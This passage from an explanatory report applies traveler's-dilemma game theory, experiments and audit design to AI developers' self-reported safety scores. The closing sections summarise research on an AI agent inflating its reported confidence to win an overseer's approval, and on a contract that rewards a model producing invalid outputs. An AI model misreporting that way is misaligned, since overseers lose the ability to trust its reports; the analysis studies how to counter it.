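The theory's weak point is β, which researchers often estimate from the same data they are trying to explain, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, instead derives β from the game. He starts with random choice and raises β in small steps, letting the players adjust to each other at each step. He stops when their choices no longer settle down because, he argues, players cannot learn to judge payoffs more precisely while their rival's behaviour keeps changing.

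Compte applies this to claims from 80 to 200. Logit choices depend only on differences between payoffs, so the same results hold, shifted up by 100, for a scale from 180 to 300. On that scale, the most common report is 260 when R is 10. It falls as R rises and reaches 180 once R is above 40, though many higher reports still have some probability. Compte also finds that if players make small slips when carrying out their choices, the learning process becomes more stable, and intended reports fall to the minimum when R is large.

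None of these probabilities depends on the true score. Kovach and Tserenjigmid's extension could change that by allowing some options to be *focal*, meaning that players choose them more often than their payoffs justify. An option might be focal because it is easy to notice or leaves little to regret. Honest reporting might be focal for two firms with the same known true score. If the true score is 4 on the short scale and being focal is worth two extra units, the odds of reporting 4 rather than a neighbouring score rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, before the rival adjusts. This application is hypothetical, since Kovach and Tserenjigmid do not study false reports.

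### Players who reason only a few steps

In level-*k* reasoning, firms still choose best replies, but each firm thinks only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 firm does not think about its rival. A level-1 firm gives the best reply to a level-0 firm, a level-2 firm to a level-1 firm, and so on. Pradelski and Tarbush note in *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2026) that laboratory studies often place most people at level 2 or 3.

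The prediction depends on what a level-0 firm does. Suppose first that, on the scale from 180 to 300, a level-0 firm reports the maximum. A level-1 firm then reports 299, a level-2 firm reports 298 and a level-3 firm reports 297. The best reply to a known number above the minimum is one point less as long as R, the size of the bonus and the penalty, is above 1, so these reports are the same whether R is 5 or 180.

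Suppose instead that a level-0 firm picks a number at random. A level-1 firm then increases its expected payoff by raising its report *k* as long as 300 − *k* is greater than 2R. When R is 5, it stops at 290, though 291 is equally good, and each higher level reports about a point less than the level below it. When R is 180, raising the report never helps, so level 1 and every higher level report 180.

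A third possibility, which suits the reporting problem better, is that a firm that does not think about its rival reports its true score. If both true scores are 250, level 1 reports 249 and level 2 reports 248, again for any R above 1. The regulator would then learn almost exactly how safe the products are, which no version of the Nash prediction allows. The theory does not determine which of these starting points is right.

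Some researchers predict how people play with models that combine limited reasoning and random errors. Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, acknowledges that earlier work found these models more accurate than their rivals, but objects that they can explain departures from the Nash equilibrium only as miscalculation or shallow thinking. He finds that explanation hard to accept when the payoffs are simple, or when people stay as far from the equilibrium as they do in the traveler's dilemma with a small bonus.

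In his alternative model, players first forecast how the game would go if they acted as a coalition, allowing for the temptation to defect, and then play according to the most favourable forecast. A larger bonus and penalty, R, makes defection more tempting and more harmful to a player who still cooperates, so the predicted rate of cooperation falls.

### High reports that spread through a population

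Firms may also choose their reports by copying what works. Ramírez and colleagues model a large population in which claims that earn more become more common. If nobody tries anything new, the lowest claim takes over whatever the size of R, because each claim loses out to the one just below it and the population moves down the scale one step at a time.

High claims survive if some players keep trying other numbers. In one simulation, with claims up to 100 and a bonus and penalty (R) of 2, 70% of new players switch to a random claim, and 96 becomes the most common claim. Players who claim 96 do well because they often meet others who also claim high numbers. The random switching also helps explain why the most common claim is 96, because it makes the population resemble a rival who picks entirely at random, and 96 is a best reply to such a rival.

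That much randomness would be hard to defend as a description of firms preparing reports for a regulator. Another model needs less. In it, two players repeatedly compare what they earned with what another, randomly chosen claim would have earned, and usually switch if the alternative is better. A player at 2 whose rival is at 50 would have earned more with most claims between those two, so it jumps up instead of creeping down. When R is small and players respond strongly to payoffs, claims move up and down near the top of the scale without settling.

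These jumps need pairs of claims far enough apart to form a coordination game, in which matching the high claim gives a higher payoff than undercutting it with the low one. On a scale from 180 to 300, thousands of pairs meet this condition when R is 5, but none do when R is 180, because no two claims are more than 120 points apart. Every pair is then a prisoner's dilemma, and Ramírez and colleagues find that the same learning process produces no cooperation in that game.

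### Players who guard against a bad outcome

A firm that has no idea what its rival will report might choose the report whose largest possible regret is smallest. Halpern and Pass define regret as the difference between what a player earned and the most it could have earned against the rival's actual choice. For example, if R is 5, A reports 300 and B reports 299, then A earns 294. It could have earned 303 by reporting 298, so its regret is 9.

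On the scale from 180 to 300 with R at 5, every report from 290 to 300 has a largest regret of 9, and every lower report has a larger one. Reporting 289, for example, gives a regret of 10 if the rival reports 300. Halpern and Pass then apply the rule again, assuming that the rival also stays between 290 and 300. The best report is then 291, with a largest regret of 8.

When R is 180, a firm that reports 180 faces a largest regret of 119, which occurs if its rival reports 300. Any higher report risks a regret of at least 180, because the firm earns nothing if its rival reports 180. The firm therefore reports 180. Between these two cases, the chosen report falls by two points for each unit added to R until R reaches about 60, and then stays at or next to the bottom of the scale.

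The rule does not assume that a firm knows what its rival will do, an assumption Halpern and Pass consider unreasonable in a game played once. Capraro objects that the rule predicts poorly in other games. It predicts that nobody cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, although many people do.

The *optimin* rule in *One for all, all for one* (Ismail 2019) also looks at the worst case, but excludes some possibilities as implausible. Under this rule, players consider a tacit agreement before they choose. Each works out the worst it could do by keeping to the agreement, assuming the other player would break it only for profit. An agreement passes if no alternative would improve one player's worst case without making the other's worse.

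In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, Ismail (2023) concludes that this rule selects the highest claims in the traveler's dilemma when R is small and the lowest when R is large. Suppose two firms, A and B, consider an agreement to report 300, and R is 5. B could profit by reporting any number from 296 to 299 instead. A would do worst if B reported 296, which would leave A with 291, but no agreement on a lower common report guarantees as much. If R is 180, B could report 180 and collect 360, leaving A with nothing, whereas an agreement on 180 guarantees each firm 180. The best common report under this rule falls from 300 to 180 when R rises from 60 to 61.

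In Pradelski and Tarbush's *satisficing equilibrium*, each player only needs to choose one of its top *k* replies, not the best one. For a game with claims from 2 to 11 and a bonus and penalty, R, of 2, they find that every pair of equal claims qualifies if players accept their second-best reply. A larger R makes high equal reports harder to sustain. If both firms report 300 and R is 5, either firm would earn more with any of four lower reports, so 300 is its fifth-best reply. With R at 180, it would earn more with any of the 120 lower reports, so 300 is its worst reply. The theory does not predict which of the qualifying pairs the players will choose.

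### Comparing the predictions

The table gives the predictions for a scale from 180 to 300 and adds a middle value of R, where the theories differ more clearly. The quantal response entries follow Compte's method.

| Theory | R = 5 | R = 50 | R = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Quantal response (most common report) | 260 or higher | 180 | 180 |
| Regret minimisation | 291 | 201 | 180 |
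| Optimin (common reports) | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Level 1, random starting point | 290 or 291 | 200 or 201 | 180 |
| Level 1, starting point of 300 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Evolution with diversity | High | Depends on the amount of diversity | Low |

An experiment that used only R = 5 and R = 180 could count against the Nash equilibrium, or against level-*k* reasoning that starts from 300. It would do little to separate the other theories, since they all predict high reports at R = 5 and low reports at R = 180. Adding R = 50 would help, because their predictions there range from 180 to 300. Testing several middle values would be better still, because optimin predicts a sudden drop in reports as R rises, while regret minimisation predicts a steady decline.

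Regret minimisation and level 1 with a random starting point predict almost the same report at every R. An experiment could distinguish them by telling players how others have behaved. If players learn that past rivals nearly always reported 250, a firm that best replies to its expectations should report 249, whereas a firm that minimises its largest possible regret should ignore the information, since a rival could still report anything.

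Varying the bonus and the penalty separately would especially help a regulator who can only fine. Suppose the penalty is 180 and there is no bonus. Every pair of equal reports is then a Nash equilibrium, and optimin selects 300 because neither firm can profit by deviating when both report 300. Regret minimisation and level 1 with a random starting point both predict 180, because their predictions depend on the sum of the bonus and the penalty. If these two theories are more accurate, a heavy comparison fine would push reports to the bottom of the scale even with no reward for undercutting.

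Experimenters could also change only the true score. Every prediction in the table would stay the same. If reports moved with the true score, players would have to be using it as a focal point, starting their reasoning from it, or valuing honesty for its own sake.

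## What people do in traveler's dilemma experiments

In experiments, people claim close to the lowest permitted amount, as the Nash equilibrium predicts, when R, the size of the bonus and penalty, is large. When R is small, most people claim near the top of the range, and their claims do not fall with practice.

### Six values of R over ten rounds

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt published an experiment in 1999 that varied only R. Holt describes the design in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Each session had about 10 to 12 people, who were randomly paired again for each of ten rounds. In every round, each person claimed between 80 and 200 cents. If everyone had always claimed the maximum, each person would have earned $20 in total.

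Different groups played with different values of R in the experiment. Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* gives the average claims in the last three rounds. The final column of the table shows where each average falls between the lowest claim (0%) and the highest (100%). The Nash prediction is 80 cents in every row.

| R (cents) | Average claim in the last three rounds (cents) | Position in the range |
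|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 96% |
| 10 | 186 | 88% |
| 20 | 119 | 33% |
| 25 | 138 | 48% |
| 50 | 85 | 4% |
| 80 | 81 | 1% |

Claims were higher at an R of 25 than at 20, which breaks the pattern. Each session had few people, all reacting to one another, so one reversal is not surprising. The overall effect of R is still significant at the 1% level.

With practice, the groups moved in opposite directions. With R at 80, the average claim started at about 120 and approached 80 in the last four rounds. With R at 5, it started at about 180, reached 196 in the fifth round and stayed above 190. Behaviour converged on the Nash equilibrium only when R was large, although Goeree and Holt write that most game theorists seem to expect it to converge eventually, under the right conditions.

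The result for R = 50 also helps to distinguish between the theories in the previous section. On this scale, optimin predicts claims of 200, and level-*k* reasoning that starts from the maximum predicts claims just below 200. The group's average claim was 85, although its members had already practiced for several rounds, which neither theory assumes.

### Why small bonuses do not start a race to the bottom

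Holt had ten teams of two students play the game in a class at the University of Virginia, again with claims from 80 to 200 and with R at 10. The average claim was 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, when individual claims still ranged from 110 to 200.

One team opened with the equilibrium claim of 80. Its rival claimed 195, so the team earned 90. Its next three rivals claimed 117, 117 and 100. Staying at 80 would have earned the team 90 in each of the four rounds, or 360 in total. Claiming 200 every time would have earned it 489, even with the penalty in all four rounds. The team raised its claims and finished at 120. The highest-earning team in the class claimed 177 on average.

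Teams that had claimed less than their rival tended to raise their claim in the next round, and teams that had claimed more tended to lower it. But claims stayed widely spread, so it was hard to guess which number would just undercut the next rival.

Holt then raised R to 50 for ten more rounds. Claims fell to 80 after the first several rounds. These were the same students, so they were able to undercut each other when doing so paid enough.

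Under the manager's rule, a firm that reported the minimum because that is the equilibrium would likewise do badly against rivals who reported high scores. It would have to estimate what its rivals actually report, and with a small R the most profitable report could well be a high score.

### One decision, with R at 5 or 180

Repeated rounds let people learn, but they may also encourage cooperation. To avoid this, Goeree and Holt had 50 economics undergraduates play the game once with R at 5 and once with R at 180. Claims could be any whole number from 180 to 300. The students played other games between the two decisions, and the order changed from session to session. In the instructions, Goeree and Holt asked the students to make up their own numerical examples to make sure they understood the payoffs.

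When R was 180, close to 80% of the students claimed 180, the equilibrium, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280.

Most people chose one end of the range and many of the rest were much nearer the other end, which these averages obscure. If exactly 80% claimed 300 when R was 5, the other 20% must have averaged about 200 for the overall average to be 280. Similarly, the minority who did not choose 180 when R was 180 must have averaged about 285.

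Most students chose well in both games. Suppose R is 5 and a student's rival claims 300 with a probability of 80% and 200 otherwise. Claiming 300 earns 279 on average and claiming 299 earns about 282, while claiming 180, the equilibrium claim in both games, earns only 185. Now suppose R is 180 and the rival claims 180 with a probability of 80% and 285 otherwise. Claiming 180 then earns 216 on average, while claiming 300 earns 21.

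Some of the high claims are probably simple mistakes. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment with an individual decision in which it is easy to see who fails to choose the highest-paying option. Many people made this error after reading fairly standard instructions, and the best ways of reinforcing the instructions eliminated only half of the errors. But confusion alone cannot explain why the same students moved from one end of the range to the other when R changed. Confused players would also be unlikely to raise their claims over several rounds, as the groups with a small R did.

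### Professional game theorists

People who know the equilibrium argument also tend to ignore it when R is small. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to play the game once. Each entrant submitted a strategy, which could mix claims at random, and an estimate of the others' average strategy. Very few expected and played the Nash equilibrium, and a fifth played the highest claim.

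The blogger Adam Nash (2007) reports in *The Travelers Dilemma* that 51 entrants played Basu's original version for real money, with claims from 2 to 100. Of the 45 who chose a single number, 3 chose 2 and 10 chose 100.

The entrants who chose 100 are the hardest to explain, because a suitable mixture of lower claims always earns more, but high claims in general are easier to understand. Becker and colleagues suggest treating the game as one of *incomplete information*, in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Suppose an expert thinks that four opponents in five will claim 2 and the fifth will claim 100. Claiming 2 earns $2.40 on average. Claiming 99 earns nothing against an opponent who claims 2 but $101 against one who claims 100, which averages about $20. So even a player who strongly believes that others will follow the theory can earn more by departing from it.

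Holt set up an online version with claims from 80 to 200 and R at 10. Visitors play five rounds against claims that law students had made earlier, which averaged about 180. They then see how their earnings compare with those of a law student who faced the same claims. One visitor, a Nobel prize-winning economist, kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25% less than the student.

If technical knowledge does not lower claims, a regulator cannot assume that firms with expert advisers will report the minimum, because the experts would also have to believe that rival firms would report it.

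### Whose penalty matters

In the experiments described so far, both players had the same bonus and penalty, R. When R rises, a player has two reasons to claim less: the penalty for making the higher claim is larger, and the rival, facing the same change, will probably claim less too. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca separated these reasons by setting each player's R independently to a low or high value, which gave four combinations.

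Changing only a player's own R had the same effect on claims as changing both players' R together. Raising the rival's R also reduced claims, but only when the player's own R was low, so players did not entirely ignore their rival's incentives. When their own R was high, they already had a strong reason to claim little, which may explain why the rival's R made no further difference.

This suggests that a regulator who raised the penalty for one firm would mainly change that firm's report. The rival might also lower its report if it had little at stake itself, but the regulator could not count on that.

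The design treats a player's bonus and penalty as a single quantity, so it cannot show which of the two people respond to.

### Penalties without a bonus

A closely related game provides some evidence on fines alone. In the *minimum-effort game*, each player chooses a number, called an effort. Everyone benefits from the lowest effort in the group, but each player pays for their own. Holt describes an experiment that he and Goeree ran with efforts between $1.10 and $1.70. Each player's payoff was

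M − cE,

where M is the lower of the two efforts, E is the player's own effort and c is the cost of effort. This can be rewritten as

(1 − c)M − c(E − M).

The first term rises with the lower number, as in the traveler's dilemma. The second penalizes the player with the higher number in proportion to the gap between the two, and the player with the lower number gets no bonus. Every pair of equal efforts is a Nash equilibrium if c is between 0 and 1, just as every pair of equal reports was when the regulator could only impose fines.

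Holt and Goeree set the cost of effort, c, at 0.25 in three sessions and at 0.75 in three others. The penalty for each point of difference was a third of the value of one point on the lower number in the first case and three times that value in the second. Each session again had 10 to 12 people in random pairs for ten rounds. In the first round, efforts averaged about $1.35 to $1.50 whatever the cost. By the last round, they averaged $1.60 with the low cost and $1.25 with the high cost.

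A heavy penalty therefore lowered the numbers people chose, even though nobody gained by undercutting. If firms behaved the same way, and a regulator fined whichever of two firms reported the higher safety score, raising the fine would lower the scores without making them more honest.

The size of the group also mattered. In an experiment that Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1990, players chose efforts from 1 to 7 and lost one point for every point by which they exceeded the lowest effort in their group. In groups of 14 to 16, most people began at 6 or 7, but no group had a minimum above 4 in the first round. The minimum then fell to 1 in every group, and by the tenth round almost everyone chose 1. Pairs who stayed together coordinated on the highest effort. When the experimenters kept changing the pairs, average efforts ended up in the middle of the range.

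Holt and Goeree also found that efforts fell sharply when the game had three players instead of two. A rule that compared all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index might therefore produce much lower reports than one that compared two, even with the same fine.

### Choosing first without being seen

The order in which firms report could affect how people think even when the second firm cannot see the first's report. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, whose authors include Capra and Holt from the 1999 experiment, tested this with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California in autumn 2025.

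Claims ranged from 4 to 8 in steps of 0.5, and R was 1, so the only equilibrium was for both players to claim 4. Each participant played once with simultaneous choices and once as either the first or the second mover, without learning results in between. Participants earned an average of $20.86 for a session of about 30 minutes, which also included two games about trust.

| | Average claim | Share claiming the minimum of 4 |
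|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choices | 5.94 | 26% |
| First movers | 5.57 | 37% |
| Second movers | 6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers, the opposite of what one theory predicted. According to that theory, if first movers act as though their rival could see their claim, they should claim the maximum of 8, like a firm that publishes its report first, and second movers should claim 7.5. Capra, Holt and Lin suggest that moving first makes people examine the strategic problem more closely.

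First and second movers differed significantly in their claims (*p* = 0.039) and in the share choosing 4 (*p* = 0.009). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the order had no real effect. The evidence for a difference from simultaneous choices is weaker. For the share choosing 4, the *p*-values were 0.083 for first movers and 0.058 for second movers, both above the usual limit of 0.05. First movers also claimed 0.27 less on average than they had in the simultaneous game, but this was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.041), which looks for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would double the *p*-value to about 0.08.

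If the effect is real and applies to firms, a regulator that staggered its filing dates might get somewhat lower scores from the firm that filed first. The gap between first and second movers was 0.57 points, about 14% of the range, which is small compared with the effect of R in the 1999 experiment.

The simultaneous results fit well with the 1999 experiment. An R of 1 is a quarter of the range from 4 to 8, and the average claim was 49% of the way up. In 1999, an R of 25 was about a fifth of the range, and the average claim was 48% of the way up. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since one group played once and the other had several rounds of practice. Still, it suggests that a regulator should judge the size of R against the width of the scale.

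### Decisions made by groups

Before a firm's safety score reaches a regulator, engineers normally run the tests, lawyers read the report and executives approve it. Experiments with individuals may therefore be a poor guide to what a firm would do.

Morone, Morone and Germani (2014), in *Individual and Group Behaviour in the Traveler's Dilemma*, found that groups made claims closer to the equilibrium than individuals did and reacted more strongly to changes in R, the size of the reward and penalty. One possible reason is that only one member has to notice the advantage of undercutting and explain it to the others.

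The results from Holt's classroom teams are consistent with this, although he did not set out to compare teams with individuals. With R at 10, the ten teams claimed 146 on average in the final round, while individuals in the 1999 experiment averaged 186 over their last three rounds. This is only weak evidence because the settings were so different. The teams' claims were still far above the equilibrium of 80, so deciding in pairs did not remove the effect of a small R.

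If firms behave like groups, a comparison rule would affect them more than most of the student results suggest. A bonus and penalty that left individuals' claims near the top of the range could push firms' claims noticeably lower. A regulator that relied on the results for individuals might set R too high and receive safety scores well below the true ones.

### From students to firms

The biggest difference between the students and a firm is that the students in the main experiments had no true value to misreport. A student who claimed 300 was not lying, so the results don't measure how often people lie or how large their lies are. A firm with a true safety score of 60 that reports 100 makes a false statement, which its staff may be unwilling to do. They may be just as unwilling to report 2, given how many of Umbhauer's students claimed close to the luggage's true value. Experiments in which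 people can lie for money provide better evidence about this reluctance.

The missing true value also limits what a regulator could achieve by adjusting R. Average claims in the 1999 experiment ranged from 195 down to 81, so at some R the average report would probably equal the average true score. But that match would be a coincidence, and the regulator still would not know which product was safer.

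Firms also have far more at stake than a few dollars. Larger stakes might make them calculate more carefully, but that would not always lead to lower reports. In the game with R at 5, the best reply to what the other students did was close to the maximum. Compte also cites earlier experiments in which multiplying all the payoffs had little effect on behaviour, a result his model reproduces. The ratio of R to the value of a point may therefore matter more than the amount of money, though no experiment has offered students stakes close to the value of a product launch.

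The students' rivals were anonymous, and in the repeated experiments they changed every round. AI developers know who their competitors are and will meet them again. This probably makes high reports easier to sustain when only two firms compete, as it did for the fixed pairs in the minimum-effort game. It might help less in a larger industry, since the large groups in that game also stayed together for all ten rounds and their choices still fell to the minimum.

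The way a regulator describes the payoffs could also matter. Students usually divide gains, while a firm that reports a capability score is trying to avoid duties and fines, and people may treat gains and losses differently. To study this, Ispano and Schwardmann designed a one-off, anonymous traveler's dilemma in which they described the payoffs to some subjects as gains and to others as losses. They chose a laboratory because it is often hard to know elsewhere whether someone regards an outcome as a loss. It would be equally hard to know whether a firm regards an extra inspection as a loss or as a normal part of doing business.

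In an experiment closer to competition between firms, Capra and colleagues (2002), whose work Holt also describes, had subjects act as sellers who set prices. The seller with the lower price won the customers who compared prices, and the other seller had to match that price to sell anything. The only Nash equilibrium was a price equal to the cost of production, however many customers compared prices. Yet average prices depended strongly on how much a seller gained by having the lower price, just as claims depend on R. The subjects were not real firms, but the main result evidently does not depend on the lost-luggage story.

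## Audits, fines and scoring rules that depend on the true score

In the traveler's dilemma, the players' payoffs don't depend on what the antiques are worth. Audits can make the two firms' payoffs depend on the true score, θ, if a regulator sometimes checks a report against θ and fines the firm for any difference. The next few pages add fines to the same constructed model of two firms.

### How large the fine must be

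Suppose the regulator audits each firm with probability *p*, and an audited firm pays a fine of F for each point its report is above or below θ. For a firm that cares only about its average payoff, this is equivalent to losing f = *p*F for each point of misstatement. The bonus and penalty, R, and the rule for the agreed score stay the same.

The table shows what firm A earns if both products have a true score of 90, B reports 90, R is 5 and f is 6.

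| A reports | Agreed score | Bonus or penalty | Expected fine | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | +5 | 60 | 25 |
| 89 | 89 | +5 | 6 | 88 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 91 | 90 | −5 | 6 | 79 |

Undercutting an honest rival by one point changes a firm's payoff by R − 1 − f. A deeper cut earns the same bonus but leaves the firm with a lower payoff, and a report above 90 brings both the penalty and a fine. Honest reporting by both firms is therefore a Nash equilibrium when f is at least R − 1.

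Honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium. If R is 5 and f is 4.5, both firms could also settle on 89 and earn 84.5 each. A firm that switched to 90 would save 4.5 in expected fines but lose 5 for being the higher reporter, so it would earn 84. A firm that undercut to 88 would also earn 84.

This second equilibrium disappears once f is above R. Honesty then earns a firm more than any other report, whatever its rival does:

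- Understating by one point can win the bonus or avoid the penalty, but not both. The gain is at most R, which is less than the fine.
- Understating by two or more points can turn the penalty into the bonus, a gain of less than 2R. The fine is more than 2R.
- Overstating by *k* points raises the agreed score by at most *k* and never wins the bonus. The fine is more than *k*, because f is above R and R is above 1.

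Honest reporting by both firms is then the only equilibrium. How well the firms reason about each other no longer matters, because a firm facing this fine can ignore its rival.

If R is 5 and the regulator audits one report in five, f is 0.2 × F, so F must be above 25. With F between 20 and 25, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is a shared report one point too low. If the regulator can audit only one report in fifty, F must be above 250. A firm caught misstating its score by ten points would then owe more than 2,500 units, although the best possible score is worth only 100. Many firms could not pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay has no extra effect. A legal maximum on fines causes the same problem.

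Smaller fines still limit how far reports stray from the true score. With F at 10, f is 2, and a firm gains by undercutting an honest rival, because reporting 89 earns it 92. The rival then reports 88, and the reports fall to 87 and then 86. Against a report of 86, the next firm earns 81 by reporting the true score of 90 and only 80 by reporting 85, so it goes back to 90. No pair of fixed reports is stable, but a firm never has a good reason to report less than 86 or more than 90, so the regulator would know the true score to within four points. The earlier outcome, in which both firms report 2, remains stable only if F is below about 0.28.

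The same conditions apply to capability scores under the mirrored rule, where the higher reporter gains the bonus.

### The safer firm pays for being safer

Suppose A's product has a true score of 90 and B's has a true score of 30. An f above R still makes honesty each firm's best choice, because that result doesn't depend on the rival's true score. An f of exactly R is also enough to keep two honest firms from changing their reports, but a fine that large is necessary only when the products are one point apart. With a gap of 60, A would have to understate its score by 60 points to escape a penalty of 5, so even a small fine deters it. B is tempted to overstate its score, since each point it adds raises the agreed score by one, but an f of 1 removes that temptation.

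Both firms now report truthfully, but A is worse off for being safer. The regulator applies B's score of 30 to both firms, gives B the bonus and charges A the penalty. With R at 5, A earns 25 and B earns 35. If A's product had been as poor as B's, A would have earned 30, which is 5 units more.

This weakens A's reason to invest in safety and can lead both firms to make their products less safe. If both products have a true score of 90 and A lets its own slip to 89, A earns 94 and B earns 84. B then gains by letting its score slip to 88. Honest firms that choose how safe to make their products face the same payoffs as the two travelers, so they undercut each other on actual safety instead of reported scores, as the two AI agents that jointly provided a service did. Customers and courts may give real firms other reasons to keep their products safe, but this rule works against those reasons.

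A regulator with good audits can avoid the problem by judging each firm on its own report. A firm then gains one unit for each point it adds to its safety score, so honesty is its best choice whenever f is above 1. At an audit rate of one in five, F must be above 5 instead of 25. Firm A earns 90, firm B earns 30, and each gains one unit for every point of real improvement. The regulator can still compare the reports to decide whom to audit, as in the pollution study by Goeschl and colleagues.

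A comparison rule helps more when audits are weak and the products are similar. Suppose f is only 0.1. If two firms with a true score of 90 are each judged on their own report, both will report 100. With a bonus and penalty of 1.1, they can no longer settle on any shared score above 90, because a firm that undercuts such a score wins the bonus and reduces its fine. Every equilibrium then lies between 79 and 90. The rule works only for similar products. A firm with a true score of 30 would still exaggerate if its rival's true score were 90.

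### Misstatements that an audit cannot find

The analysis so far assumes that an audit always reveals the true score. If an audit detects a misstatement only with probability *q*, the expected fine falls to *pq*F. When R is 5 and one report in five is audited, F must be above 50 to deter misstatement if *q* is 0.5, and above 250 if *q* is 0.1. No fine is large enough if audits never detect misstatements.

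Chen (2026) proves a general version of this in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*. A company that runs an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as issuing refunds) tells its insurer which model the agent uses. Less reliable models get stricter terms, so the company may want to name a more reliable one. The insurer tracks how often the agent fails and charges a penalty if the failures do not fit the declared model. The company can never gain by lying if and only if the penalty is at least the gain from each possible lie divided by the chance of detecting that lie. A lie worth 100 units that the insurer detects 80% of the time requires a penalty of 125, while a lie worth 10 units that it detects 1% of the time requires 1,000.

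According to Chen, an insurer that has no chance of detecting a profitable lie can improve its checks, remove the false answer from the list of permitted declarations, or accept that some companies will lie.

These results matter for AI scores because some methods of misreporting are much easier for an auditor to find than others. If the firm keeps its test records, an auditor can use them to spot an invented score or to find the other four runs behind a best-of-five score. Weak elicitation may leave no trace, because the records are accurate and the auditor would have to repeat the test with better tools to learn what the model can do. Heavy fines could therefore lead firms to test weakly instead of falsifying results. A regulator might do more by limiting firms' choices, for example by prescribing the number of attempts and the tools in advance.

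Chen also describes how a company can look safe without making a false statement. An AI agent that produces badly formatted output cannot carry out any action, harmful or not. If the contract counts this as a safe outcome and charges nothing for it, the company gains from an unreliable model whenever the charges it avoids exceed the value of the lost work and the cost of the failure. In test runs, about 36% of outputs from one model, Kimi-K2.5, were invalid, while three other models produced no invalid outputs. The contract would have rewarded using the less reliable model under 45 of 48 combinations of assumed business values. Because those values are assumed, the 45 cases illustrate the incentive but don't measure how common it is. Chen proposes charging a fee for each failure and sending the case to a person. A safety test that scored garbled answers as refusals would need a similar correction.

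### Lower fines for firms that come forward

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a way to get more out of a limited number of audits. A firm that admits a violation before anyone finds it pays slightly less than the fine it would face on average by staying silent, so guilty firms prefer to confess. They still expect to pay almost as much as before, so the penalty deters violations almost as well, and the regulator doesn't have to spend money catching firms that confess.

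In the safety-score game, suppose the fine F is 30 per point and the regulator audits one report in five, so that a misstatement costs 6 per point on average. The regulator could let firms correct a filed score by paying 5.5 per point. A firm that discovers a faulty test after filing would then have a reason to report it, which is useful because the fines in this model apply to honest errors too.

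The discount must be small. If a correction cost only 1 per point, a firm could undercut its rival, collect the bonus of 5 and then correct its score, unless the regulator took the bonus back. The offer must also end when an audit begins, because a firm that knows the auditors are coming will always confess. The offer does not deter misstatements that audits cannot find, because a firm that expects no fine will not pay 5.5 to avoid one.

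### Paying for accurate forecasts

A regulator that cannot observe the true score may still observe its consequences. It could ask a firm for the probability of some later event, such as an outside team breaking a chatbot's safeguards within a month of release, and pay the firm according to the forecast's accuracy. If the payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, an honest forecast earns the most on average.

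The best known is the Brier score. In the version used here, a firm that forecasts *r* receives

1 − (*r* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the firm believes the chance of a break-in is 10%. If it says 10%, it receives 0.19 when the break-in happens and 0.99 when it does not, which averages 0.91. If it says 2%, it receives about 0.04 or almost 1, which averages 0.9036. The difference, 0.0064, is the square of the 0.08 by which it shaded its forecast. Any other false forecast also loses the square of its distance from the firm's belief.

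Squaring the error is essential. If the firm received 1 − |*r* − *y*| instead and the true risk were 10%, it would earn 0.82 on average by reporting 10% and 0.90 by reporting 0%, so the rule would reward it for denying any risk.

But the same squaring makes small lies very cheap. If the prize for a perfect forecast is €1 million, reporting a 10% risk as 2% costs the firm €6,400 on average. If the lower figure helps it win even one customer, the firm may well gain more than it loses.

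### When the forecast also decides approval

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies this conflict for an AI agent that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. An overseer rewards accuracy with a proper scoring rule and uses the same report to decide whether to allow the action. Earlier researchers had shown that such a decision generally destroys the incentive to be honest. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the overseer cannot avoid this by choosing a better approval rule. To separate good cases from bad, the rule has to jump or bend somewhere as the report rises, and wherever it does, some agents gain by changing their reports. Under the Brier score, a rule that rises in a straight line would shift every report by the same amount. The overseer could correct for that shift, but the rule could not separate good cases from bad.

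In the main example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 Brier-score units to the agent. If the overseer approves every report of 40% or more, an agent whose true chance is 20% can claim 40%, losing 0.2², or 0.04, on the score and gaining 0.09 from approval. Every agent with a true chance of 10% or more is approved.

The overseer can solve this by raising the approval threshold to allow for exaggeration. An agent with a true chance of exactly 40% can exaggerate by up to 0.3 before the penalty exceeds the benefit of approval, since 0.3² is 0.09, so the overseer approves only reports of 70% or more.

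| True chance of success | Cost of claiming 70% | What the agent reports | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 30% | No |
| 35% | 0.1225 | 35% | No |
| 50% | 0.04 | 70% | Yes |
| 60% | 0.01 | 70% | Yes |
| 80% | – | 80% | Yes |

The overseer approves exactly the actions it would have approved if it had known the truth, without needing to know how common good and bad cases are. Approval could also become gradually more likely between 40% and 70% instead of switching at a single bar, as long as the probability never rises fast enough to tempt an agent below 40% to misreport.

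The reports remain inflated, with all agents whose true value is between 40% and 70% claiming 70%. This is harmless if the overseer uses the number only to approve or reject, but harmful if it also publishes the number, averages it with others or bases a fee on it. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer could restore honest reports by charging the agent exactly what approval is worth to it, but this would not improve the decisions.

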